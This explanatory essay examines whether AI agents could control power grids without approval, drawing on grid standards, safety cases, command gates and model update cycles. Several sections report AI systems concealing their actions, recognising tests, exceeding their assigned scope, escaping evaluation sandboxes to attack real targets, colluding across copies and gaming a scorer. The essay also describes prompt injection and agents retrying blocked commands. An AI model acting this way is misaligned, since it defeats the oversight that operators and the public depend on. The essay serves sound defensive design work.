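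METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, because it has too few long tasks. The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the set are that long. Even if a model completed all five, its true failure rate on such tasks could be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A precise time horizon would still be little help in deciding whether to trust an agent for a whole shift, because it is the task length at which the model fails half the time.

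METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's bad behaviour, which included concealing what it had done, was obvious enough for OpenAI to catch. If later models behaved much better in tests, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ruling this out would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

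Models also fail in ways that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that works on long tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited use. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but OpenAI found out what they were missing only after the model had acted.

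Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), policy specialists at US think tanks, see the weakness as general. They write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and they want any new oversight body to state that its early evaluations carry only provisional confidence.

Tests are much better at showing that a model should not have authority than that it should, because a modest number of bad results can justify holding a model back, while it takes thousands of clean ones to justify letting it act. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and more likely to exceed its assigned task.

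### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and say the debate about applying them to advanced AI is still young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

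The stated use matters because no system is dependable in every respect. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) therefore wants developers to spell out exactly what they claim. "This model is safe" gives a reviewer nothing to check. A hypothetical utility might claim instead that an agent can reconnect lines after storms in one region, without approval, and take a harmful action less than once in 10,000 decisions. It could support the claim with four pieces of evidence:

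1. The agent can issue only a few commands, and planners have simulated the effects of each.
2. It made no harmful choice in 30,000 simulated storms.
3. In a shadow trial, with its commands disconnected, it behaved as it had in the simulator.
4. Engineers marked a sample of the simulated storms by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring.

A reviewer can now see where the argument is weak. If the shadow trial took place in three calm weeks, the third item provides little evidence about storms. If the simulator's storms all came from one decade's weather records, the second item covers less than it seems to. The safety case adds no evidence and cannot fix the statistics, but it makes gaps easier to find. It also requires the utility to explain how the pieces combine, which Littlewood and Strigini found engineers usually did informally and unconvincingly.

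OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) makes a similar proposal for training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The paper concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

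The initial guidelines deal partly with the weaknesses that METR and Apollo Research found. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Developers would also attack their own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which models train) to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records, and run a live monitor that can pause a model automatically.

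These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a complete safety case for a training run would not justify letting the finished model operate a substation. Much of the proposed evidence is about containing a model that may misbehave, whereas a grid study predicts what a scheme will do. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the plan would be enough but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full.

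By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may oversee them.

### Which parts of the grid's evidence have an AI counterpart

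The evidence that justifies letting a scheme act without approval has several parts, and some transfer to a general-purpose model much better than others.

| Part of a scheme's warrant | Nearest AI counterpart | How close it comes |
|---|---|---|
| A list of triggers and actions | A stated job and a list of permitted commands | Close for the commands; nobody can list the triggers |
| Simulations of the grid with and without the action | The same simulations for each permitted command | Close, if the list is short |
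| Fixed logic that engineers can read | None | Not at all |
| A functional test that predicts behaviour in service | Statistical tests and shadow trials | Weak, especially for rare events and recognisable tests |
| Approval by an organisation other than the owner | Internal reviews, and outside tests on the developer's terms | Weak |
| Analysis of each operation afterwards | Transcripts and live monitoring | Close, and sometimes more detailed |

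Grid planners can rely on less testing because they can read an automation scheme's logic and work out how it will respond in cases they never simulated. A general-purpose model has no such readable logic, so a utility has to learn about its choices from samples, and it needs the most samples where mistakes would be worst. An update to the model can make even a large sample out of date.

Records of what happened are the closest match between grid automation and a general-purpose model. A model's transcript can include its written reasoning as well as every command, which is more than a relay's event log contains. OpenAI warns that monitoring works less well if a model doesn't put its intentions into words, so a utility would have to check the written reasoning against what the model did.

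For work where one mistake in 10,000 would be tolerable, such as sorting routine alarms, a utility with 100 simulators could run the required 30,000 trials in two days. It would then need a shadow trial long enough to show that the model sorts real alarms the same way it sorted simulated ones. Engineers would also need to mark a sample of the real and simulated alarms themselves.

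## Limiting and checking actions instead of predicting behaviour

A utility that cannot predict what a general-purpose model will choose can still limit what the model is able to do. Engineers can deny it any means of changing the grid, restrict it to a few commands, or pass each command through a check that the model does not control. If every command that gets through is safe, the utility does not need to know why the model chose it. Nuclear engineers reasoned similarly when they enclosed complicated computers in a simple logic device. This approach leaves room for a general-purpose model to act even though, as critics point out, no one can study it as fully as a relay.

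### Read access and write access

Read access lets a system look at data, while write access lets it change something, such as a database record or the position of a breaker. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a September 2026 article from the German specialist publisher Haufe, argues that access rights are a better guide to a system's authority than the word "agent". Germany's energy agency uses that word for groups of specialised programs that follow fixed rules, while its IT security office uses it for software built on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step.

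Two German projects show why the label misleads. At a distribution utility, a pilot system for grid planning requests missing documents by itself and copies details from the documents it reads into the planning data, which staff then check. By contrast, GridCompanion, a control-room agent from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, has read-only access to the utility's control, asset-management and log systems. An operator questions it in a chat window, the agent runs pre-programmed analysis tools and returns the result, and the operator decides what to do. A pilot with three German grid operators began in February 2026, according to Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future*, which presents the agent partly as an answer to a shortage of trained staff.

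The restriction on GridCompanion is a choice about how much authority to give it, since similar agents can already do more in simulation. Schäfer and Kummerow, also at Fraunhofer, tested an agent that relieved overloaded lines on simulated distribution grids by switching lines or adjusting transformers. It solved the problems consistently, but these were first experiments and no real customers depended on the result.

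An agent that can only read can still do harm through its advice. Suppose one alarm in 1,000 signals a real fault, and an agent flags 99 per cent of the real faults and 1 per cent of the harmless alarms. In 100,000 alarms it would flag 99 real faults and 999 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven warnings would be false. Operators might start to ignore it. For this reason, CISA and its partners advise utilities, in their guidance on AI in operational technology, to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. They also warn that operators may rely on an AI system so heavily that they miss whatever it misses.

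The network itself also has to enforce read-only access, because a setting in the agent's software could be wrong or an attacker could change it. The cyber agencies recommend that utilities push data out of the control network to the AI system, ideally over a one-way link, so that the system has no standing connection back in. An attacker who took over the agent could then give operators bad advice but not send a command.

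### Six German levels of autonomy

Once an agent has write access, somebody has to decide how much it may do without asking. In 2020 the power engineering society of VDE, Germany's association of electrical engineers, published six levels of autonomy for operating a grid, from fully manual to fully automatic. The levels are modelled on those for self-driving cars, according to a 2021 conference paper. The VDE levels describe which decisions software may make and carry out in real time, and Haufe suggests that the useful question to borrow from them is who starts a function and who approves it.

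VDE ETG's *Systematisierung der Autonomiestufen in der Netzbetriebsführung*, which set out the levels, argues for more automation because there are too many low- and medium-voltage grids to coordinate solar panels and flexible customers by hand, and because fast electronic equipment such as direct-current lines needs fast automatic control. By 2024, according to *Aktuelle Ergebnisse zur Aktualisierung der Roadmap Netzautomatisierung* (2024), a team was revising the levels and drafting a roadmap for reaching the higher ones. Even so, a separate VDE study of control-room technology, cited by Haufe, says that qualified staff should still make the final decisions.

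T&D World's *Securing the Grid While Adopting AI*, an American proposal, assigns particular jobs to each level. AI could advise on alarms and prepare switching plans for an operator to approve. It could act by itself only in pre-approved cases of locating a fault and restoring service around it, and a person could still override it. The proposal would ban full autonomy for anything connected to the high-voltage grid. The ban is clear, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous adjustments on connected systems.

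Zheng and colleagues' ExxonMobil framework separates what an agent is able to do from what it is permitted to do. At the middle level, an agent carries out several steps under supervision, and a person must approve each action unless somebody can reverse it or has prepared a way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at that level or below.

Autonomy levels are useful for making and recording a decision, but they do not enforce it. A utility can assign an agent to a low level and still give it a login that lets it open every breaker in the region.

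### Permitted commands, hard limits and fallbacks

Writing a rule into an agent's instructions does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. A language model cannot reliably distinguish a document's content from an instruction hidden in it, so a sentence in a maintenance note could override the utility's instructions. Haufe reports a case, documented by Germany's IT security office, in which a system crossed a set boundary this way. Dai and colleagues make the same point about optimisation, where a constraint in a prompt only makes a violation less likely. Both conclude that software outside the model has to enforce the rule.

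Consider a hypothetical agent that manages voltage with three transformers. Each transformer has a tap changer, which raises or lowers its output voltage in small steps. Engineers could restrict the agent in three ways:

- *A list of permitted commands.* The agent may move any of the three tap changers up or down one step, so it has six commands.
- *Hard limits.* A separate program blocks any command that would take a customer's voltage more than 5 per cent from normal, or that would be the eleventh step in an hour.
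- *A fixed fallback.* If the agent sends nothing valid for a minute, or a measured voltage leaves the permitted range, the transformers' ordinary automatic regulators take over.

If each of the three tap changers has 17 positions, there are 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 possible combinations. Engineers can simulate all of them at several levels of demand before the agent starts work. They don't need to know how the agent interprets its inputs, because they have already studied every combination its commands could produce. Jobs like this are where a list of permitted commands and a few limits come closest to providing the kind of evidence engineers have for a relay.

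Switching a whole region is much harder to study in advance. A hundred breakers, each open or closed, have 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible combinations. Many would be dangerous, and a list of permitted commands cannot exclude them all without also forbidding ordinary work.

The fallback also needs study. Returning to ordinary regulators is safe for the transformers, but stopping halfway through a switching sequence could leave the grid in a worse state than finishing or never starting. In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners advise utilities to set thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation or to people, and to add AI failure to their emergency procedures. They also note that people who depend on AI can lose the manual skills that a fallback requires. The agencies advise limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, because a fault could spread before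 operators noticed it.

Somebody also has to check that these restrictions exist and still work. The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E) lists 111 controls for this purpose, meaning requirements that an auditor can check, in 11 areas of risk. Rana, in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, describes the framework as an overlay on NERC's cybersecurity standards and dates the preprint to April 2026. He argues that no mandatory standard yet covers whether somebody has tampered with a model, whether its accuracy has drifted, or how its output influences operators. The controls span the life of a system under seven headings: govern, design, implement, assure, monitor, respond and recover.

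AAIGF-E is the work of one independent researcher who also offers consulting on it, so it has far less standing than a NERC standard. It also does not check individual commands. An auditor could confirm that a utility had approved its agent's permissions, logged its actions and planned for its failure, but none of that would show whether the next switching command was safe. EPRI, the research institute that many utilities fund, leads a similar effort to produce evidence templates and open-source assessment tools before AI enters utility workflows.

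### Simulating each command before it takes effect

The strongest form of this position uses the real-time contingency analysis that control rooms already run. Engineers could make every command from an agent pass through the same kind of simulation:

1. The state estimator works out the present flows and voltages from live measurements.
2. The agent proposes one command, such as opening a particular breaker.
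3. A separate program applies the command to a copy of the grid model and calculates the new flows and voltages.
4. The program then simulates the loss of each line or generator in turn from that new state.
5. If the results stay within limits every time, the program sends the command to the real breaker. Otherwise it blocks the command and alerts an operator.
6. The program waits for measurements to confirm the change before it considers another command.

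The simulation tests the effect of a proposed action, whatever the model's reasons for proposing it. A language model could receive an enormous number of different prompts, but each proposal is one command on one known grid. The evidence resembles the offline study behind a remedial action scheme, which also compares the grid with and without a particular action. The simulation has the advantage of being only minutes old, whereas the offline study can be years old.

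The main drawback is the time simulation takes. At one second per case, 100 processors could simulate 5,000 single outages in 50 seconds. That is quick enough for planned switching and for shifting generation between power stations, but far too slow for clearing a short circuit, which relays would still handle.

### A town cut off by permitted steps

Three power lines supply a hypothetical town that uses 60 megawatts and has no power station. Each line can carry 70 megawatts. An agent that schedules maintenance is allowed to disconnect any of them, since each sometimes needs repair. Because of a muddled work order, it disconnects all three, one after another.

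| Check | Open A | Then open B | Then open C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the command on the permitted list? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Are the remaining lines within their ratings? | Passes: 30 MW each | Passes: 60 MW on C | Passes: no flow at all |
| Starting from the original grid, would the town survive this step and one more failure? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| On the grid as it now is, does the town still have power? | Passes | Passes | Fails |
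| On the grid as it now is, would the town survive one more failure? | Passes | Fails | Not reached |

The list of permitted commands doesn't catch the problem because each command is acceptable on its own. The limit on line ratings doesn't catch it either, even at the last step, because a town without power overloads no lines. The third check could realistically be written, by mistake, to test all three commands against the grid as it was at the start. It would then find two other lines still in service each time.

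A simulation of the current grid blocks the last command, and the town keeps its power. Contingency analysis blocks the second command, while the town still has two lines and nobody is at risk. An operator can then look at the work order and find the error.

The last check works only if engineers tell the program to look for the right problems. Contingency analysis normally lists overloads and voltage problems, and losing line C after A and B are open causes neither, so the engineers would have to add a rule about customers losing supply. A workable rule might require an operator's approval before the agent reduces a town to its last line. A ban on leaving any place on one line would not work, because many small towns have only one.

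Several agents working at once could bring back the original problem. If one asks to open line A while another asks to open line B, and two copies of the program check the requests separately, both can pass even if opening both lines would be unsafe. Zhao and colleagues propose sending every change to an online service through a single gate. A grid would likewise need one program to handle all requests in order.

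Checking only the final state has a different flaw, because it can miss failures partway through a plan. Suppose the town runs on line A, with line C disconnected as a spare, and an agent plans to move the supply from A to C. If it opens A before it closes C, the town loses power until C is closed, even though the final state is good. Dai and colleagues argue that an operational system must respect its limits along the whole path. Here, that means simulating the grid after each step.

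### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation can show normal flows and voltages for an action that could kill someone, such as closing a breaker at one end of a line while a crew is repairing it. Utilities prevent this with tags and locks that stop anyone from energising the line, and a check on an agent's commands would have to include them.

Contingency analysis commonly calculates power flows after the grid has settled, so it can miss a generator falling out of step in the first second. That was the main concern at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming. If an agent's commands could cause this kind of instability, checking them would require slower, more detailed simulations, or limits that engineers worked out beforehand.

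The simulation also depends on a working state estimator, which the regional coordinator lacked in the hours before the 2003 blackout. A utility could require the program to block every command when its data is missing, but that rule is safe only when the grid can safely go without those commands.

When generation falls far short of demand, the grid can collapse unless a person or a device disconnects some customers in time. A check that blocks bad commands cannot supply a missing one, and a strict check could also block drastic action that an emergency required. An agent that failed to disconnect customers would pass every check because it had proposed nothing. For emergencies like this, an automatic scheme with fixed triggers remains the better-studied option.

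If the program blocks a command, a capable agent may try variations until one gets through. A human operator might do the same, but an agent can make hundreds of attempts in a minute, so any gap in the grid model becomes a possible route to an unsafe action. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and disconnecting the agent after repeated rejections.

### Work without a trusted simulator

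Engineers can trust a grid simulation because electric currents follow known physical laws and because they can compare its results with measurements every few minutes. Most work that companies want AI agents to do has no equivalent. No simulation can reliably predict how a customer will react to an email or whether a payment is fraudulent.

Actions on online services can be partly limited and checked. Engineers can try a change on a test copy of the service, release it to a small share of users, and reverse it if errors rise. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the tools that direct traffic between services can fail too, and that replaying old incidents gives a system the benefit of hindsight. Of the two systems in their survey that could change a live service, one was evaluated in a user study and the other in interactive test environments.

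Where an action can't be simulated first, being able to undo it can give some of the same protection. Haufe suggests asking what a step can change and how often it runs, whether somebody can undo it before it does damage, and whether people can verify the situation beforehand and the result afterwards. An agent's edits to a document with a saved history are easy to undo. An agent that sends money could also pass this test if the bank held each payment for a day, because people could then intervene instead of having to predict what the agent will do. An email that discloses a secret fails because no one can take it back.

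An important weakness of these substitutes compared with a simulation is that someone has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed, and an agent that makes thousands of small changes a day may produce errors faster than staff can find them. Haufe advises starting with steps whose errors people can correct in time, and adding a new function only after the previous one has been shown to work.

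### AI agents that left their assigned scope in 2026

This approach assumes that the restrictions hold, and in 2026 several did not. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked.

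At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got around its internet restrictions, and announced a pause in other work that gave its most capable models access to tools. That month it also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had shown the same weakness in internal tests by not reliably staying within its authorised scope.

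The Next Web reported in September that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the public version. But they do suggest that a more capable model will not necessarily stay within its scope more often.

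These cases are poor evidence about a voltage agent with six commands. The agents in them worked on computer security, with general-purpose tools and room to improvise, and Anthropic attributed its breaches partly to faulty test set-ups. A utility can build a much narrower agent. If the agent's only output is a choice from a short list, and a separate computer simulates that choice and holds the only credentials for the breakers, the agent has very little to exploit.

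In the July case, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents cooperated, so a utility can't assume that copies of an agent would review its commands independently. The check should instead be conventional software with fixed rules, which engineers can test as they would test a relay. The agent should have no access to that software's settings or to the measurements it uses.

A utility may be tempted to skip building a separate gate, because that requires specifying every permitted command and connecting the simulation to live data, while giving an agent an ordinary operator's login takes an afternoon. With a login, the agent could send any command the operator could, so the utility would again have to predict the model's behaviour.

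## Changing relay settings and updating AI models

The evidence for letting a system act alone applies to the version engineers studied. Utilities occasionally change relays and automatic schemes, and NERC's standards determine which changes need a new study. AI providers replace their models much more often, on their own schedule. A utility that uses a provider's model over the internet may have to accept a replacement it has not tested, and it may not always find out about the change.

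### Changes to a remedial action scheme

Under NERC's *PRC-012-2*, the owner of a remedial action scheme needs the reliability coordinator's approval again before it puts a "functionally modified" version into service. A scheme falls into this class if the owner changes:

- the outages or grid conditions that the scheme monitors;
- the actions it is designed to take;
- its hardware, unless the new part does the same job as the old one;
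- its logic, unless the owner is only correcting an existing error;
- the amount of duplicate equipment, whether by adding or removing it.

The coordinator reviews only the proposed changes, but the owner has to document how the scheme works before and after them. Retiring a scheme also needs approval.

Even a one-line edit needs approval if it makes the scheme trip a different generator, whereas an owner can replace a worn-out controller with an equivalent one without approval. The exemption for corrections is the weak point, because a corrected scheme will sometimes act differently from the one the coordinator approved, and the owner is the first to judge whether the old behaviour was an error.

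### Relay settings and the 15 per cent rule

Ordinary relays come under a different standard, NERC's *PRC-027-1*, which took effect in April 2021. The standard is meant to keep relays tripping in the intended order, starting with the one nearest the fault. Each owner must have and follow a process for new and revised settings. Engineers first update the model they use to calculate fault currents. A colleague or a checking program, for example, then reviews the settings. If the line connects to another company's equipment, the owner sends that company the proposed settings, and the two resolve any problem before the settings go in. After an emergency repair, the owner can change the settings first and tell its neighbours afterwards.

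Relay settings can also become wrong without anyone changing them. A new power station increases the current that flows into nearby faults, which can make some relays trip too soon. Owners therefore have to check settings that depend on fault current at least once every six calendar years. They can do a full coordination study, or compare the present fault current with a recorded baseline and do the study only if the two differ by 15 per cent or more.

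NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016) gives an example with a baseline of 10,000 amps. At the first check the current has risen to 11,250 amps, or 12.5 per cent above the baseline, so the owner does nothing. At the second it has reached 11,500 amps, or 15 per cent above the baseline, so the owner must do a study, and 11,500 amps becomes the new baseline. Each reading is always compared with the baseline from the last study. If it were compared with the previous reading instead, the second rise would have been only about 2 per cent, and a slow drift could have gone on indefinitely without a study.

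NERC chose 15 per cent because engineers already leave a margin in relay settings for measurement errors and unusual grid conditions, and a change of that size should fit within it. The six-year interval is a compromise between risk and engineers' time. To support it, NERC counted 151 disturbances between 2012 and 2015 in which relays had misoperated, including 17 in which incorrect settings had caused more than one misoperation. Because those figures predate the rule, settings errors seem to have been fairly uncommon without it, and the figures are little help in judging whether six years is the right interval.

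The first round of checks doesn't end until 31 December 2027, according to ReliabilityFirst (2021), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards. Owners also don't have to check early, so if fault current jumps by 30 per cent a year after a study, up to five more years could pass before anyone has to compare the figures. The rule only covers faults, but the relays that started the 1965 blackout tripped on ordinary load, which a separate standard covers.

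### Software in control systems

NERC's *CIP-010-4* requires utilities to keep a baseline record for each computerized control system that NERC classes as high or medium impact. The record lists the operating system or firmware version, other software, open network ports and security patches. Someone with authority must approve any departure from the baseline, and the utility must update the record within 30 days of the change. Before installing software, staff must check who supplied it and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

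High-impact systems face stricter requirements. Staff must test a change before it goes live, where technically feasible, and document how the test environment differs from the real one. At least every 35 days, they must check for changes to the baseline and investigate any unauthorised ones. They also assess the system for vulnerabilities every 15 months, and at least every 36 months the assessment must be active, meaning that they probe the system and don't only review documents.

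All of this would do little to control an AI model's decisions. The tests have to show that security controls, such as login restrictions and event logs, still work after a change, but not that the software still makes the same choices. A new version of a language model could pass every test and then recommend different switching. If the model ran on a provider's servers, the utility's baseline might list only the program that sends it questions. FERC (2026) has approved a successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which drops the fixed baseline but still concentrates on security controls.

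### How long AI models last

Providers usually sell access to dated versions of a model, often called snapshots. A customer that names a snapshot in its requests should keep getting that version until the provider shuts it down. The dates below for o3 and GPT-4.1 come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*. The others come from Private DevOps (2026), OpenAI's *Deprecations* and gentic news's *Claude 4.6 Migration Deadline* (2026).

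| Model | Date of version | Notice of shutdown | Shutdown | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |
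| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |

None of these models lasts two years. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*, and requests to a retired model fail. It retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. It keeps the old weights (the model's parameters) and hopes to offer past models again one day. OpenAI gives at least three months' notice for specialised variants but may give as little as two weeks for preview models, according to *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*. It can shorten either period because of safety or compliance problems.

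Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the utility's own data, doesn't prevent this. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from. From 6 January 2027, even its active customers will no longer be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, so a utility with a fine-tuned model couldn't repeat the work on the replacement.

### A model that expires soon after approval

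Suppose a utility had wanted the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to run a scheme without human approval, and had followed the timetable in PRC-012-2. The dates below assume that the utility first spends six months on its own tests, and that the coordinator then takes all of its four full calendar months, not counting the month in which the file arrives.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases the version and the utility starts testing |
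| 7 February 2026 | The utility sends its file to the coordinator |
| 11 June 2026 | OpenAI gives notice of the shutdown |
| 30 June 2026 | The coordinator approves the scheme on its last permitted day |
| 31 July 2026 | Last day to file for a replacement and be sure of an answer in time |
| 11 December 2026 | OpenAI shuts the version down |

Nearly 11 months of testing and review would have led to a little over five months of service, and the utility would have known about the shutdown before it got approval. It would then have had 50 days to test a replacement and write a new file, work that had taken six months the first time.

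The problem would have been worse with Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic gave 62 days' notice, which is shorter than the review period. A file that reached the coordinator on the day of the notice could have remained under review until 31 August, eleven weeks after Anthropic retired the model.

Both cases assume the slowest review allowed. If the coordinator needed only two weeks, as was usual in the West, the utility's own testing would take up most of the total time. The utility could also start testing newer versions as soon as they came out. But the interval of up to five years between evaluations of a scheme would be too long for a model with GPT-5's lifetime, because the provider would have replaced it three times by then.

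### Changes that a utility might not notice

A model that changes while continuing to answer is harder to deal with than one that shuts down. A shutdown is obvious because the request returns an error, and a well-designed control system then falls back on something else.

Some providers switch customers to a newer model automatically. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, planned to start upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before retiring them, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. A customer that missed the announcement would have kept getting answers, but from a different model. Azure, Amazon and Google keep their own retirement schedules, so a utility that read only the model developer's notices could have the wrong date.

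OpenAI offers dated snapshots of its models and also aliases, general names such as "gpt-5-mini" that point to whichever snapshot the company chooses. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether that alias would still work after the dated version was gone, and which model it would point to. A utility that approved the alias would also be approving any model OpenAI later assigned to it.

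Even a pinned snapshot can behave differently if the provider changes the software that runs it. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three bugs in its serving systems that had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting about 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. The model's name had not changed, and Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the problem that users were reporting.

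A utility could send the model a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers, but this would catch only large changes. If an update causes a new mistake in one decision out of 1,000, a daily check of 100 questions has about a one in ten chance of including such a case. With new questions each day, the utility would need a week to have an even chance of including one.

### Small changes and unrelated tasks

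An engineer can lengthen the time delay on a relay without changing the current at which it trips, because the two settings are separate. A language model stores all its abilities in the same weights, so training it for one task can affect others, and nobody can tell which ones by inspecting the weights.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, while the original model never did. The researchers chose both the training data and the questions to study this effect, so the figure is not an estimate of what a routine update does. However, a test limited to the retrained task would have missed the damage.

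Ordinary updates have also had uneven effects. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the later version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions over the same period. These models are long out of date, and newer ones may be steadier, but nobody could have predicted either result from the version number.

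Changing a prompt can also change how a model performs. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, a small open model, varied by up to 76 percentage points on one task. For a utility, even tidying up an agent's written instructions is therefore a change to its logic.

### Freezing, pinning and retesting

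The closest thing to a relay would be a frozen model, which the utility could get by running a model with published weights, unchanged, on its own computers. No provider could then replace or retire it. The utility would have to maintain the hardware and could not use models available only from a provider's servers. It would also need to freeze the software that runs the model, given what happened to Claude.

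Pinning a dated snapshot of a model is much easier and prevents most surprises, but only until the provider shuts that snapshot down. A contract could fill some of the gaps by requiring the provider to give notice of changes to the serving software or to keep the snapshot available for longer.

Sooner or later the utility has to move to a new version, and it can rerun the tests that justified the old one. This rarely takes too much computing time, but the utility has to compare the versions case by case, because two versions with the same score can fail on different cases. Suppose each version fails 200 of 10,000 simulated cases, for a score of 98 per cent. If only 120 of the failures are the same, the new version gets 80 cases wrong that the old one got right, and any rules or habits that operators built around the old failures no longer match the model's behaviour.

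Rules for updating AI models should also borrow the fixed baseline from PRC-027-1. If a utility accepts any version that differs from its predecessor on no more than 5 per cent of decisions, and each update alters 3 per cent, every update passes. After six updates, up to 18 per cent of decisions could differ from those of the version the coordinator originally approved. If the differences add up, comparing each version with the approved one would trigger a new review at the second update.

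### Grading changes and approving them in advance

A strict reading of PRC-012-2 would treat every new model version and prompt edit as a change of logic that needs new approval. Few utilities could work that way, but they could sort changes into classes instead, using the standard's categories as a guide.

| Change to the agent | Nearest grid counterpart | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New server, same weights and software settings | Like-for-like hardware replacement | Short retest and a record |
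| New model version or reworded instructions | Change of logic | Full retest, then a shadow trial |
| New command or new source of data | Change to actions or monitored conditions | New review by the coordinator |
| Removal of the simulation that checks commands | Less duplicate equipment | New review by the coordinator |

The classes depend on what the agent could do after the change, since a small edit to the weights can have wide effects. This classification works best for an agent like the voltage controller with six permitted commands, because a new model cannot issue any others. If the agent had an ordinary operator's login, a new version could use it in ways the old one never did, and even changes in the second class would need a full review.

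The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to avoid repeated reviews of medical devices that use AI software. A company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The company could release the retrained version if that version found at least as many strokes as the old one, with no more false alarms, on scans that doctors had already marked.

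A utility could submit a similar plan with its first file. For the voltage agent, the plan might allow any new model version that passes 30,000 simulated cases, completes a month-long shadow trial and keeps the same six commands. The coordinator would review the plan once. The utility could then switch models even within a 60-day notice period, as long as its tests were ready to run.

The comparison with medical devices has limits. A device maker decides what to change and can describe it beforehand, but a utility learns what its AI provider changed only afterward, and often only in outline. FDA plans must also keep a device within its intended use, which is easier to define for a stroke detector than for a general-purpose model. A utility's plan would therefore have to rely mainly on the tests and the limits on commands.

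### Certifying a process instead of a model

Nguyen and colleagues take this further in their advice on a US body to oversee AI. They argue that one-off certification fails for systems that change between measurements, so the body should certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one test at one time.

Grid regulators already set rules for how some changes are made and require individual approval for others. PRC-027-1 is largely a rule about process, since no outside authority approves each relay setting. Remedial action schemes need individual approval, although many small changes to them don't because they don't count as functional modifications. It seems reasonable to treat AI agents the same way, with a certified process for updates to agents that can do little harm and separate approval for the few that could black out a region.

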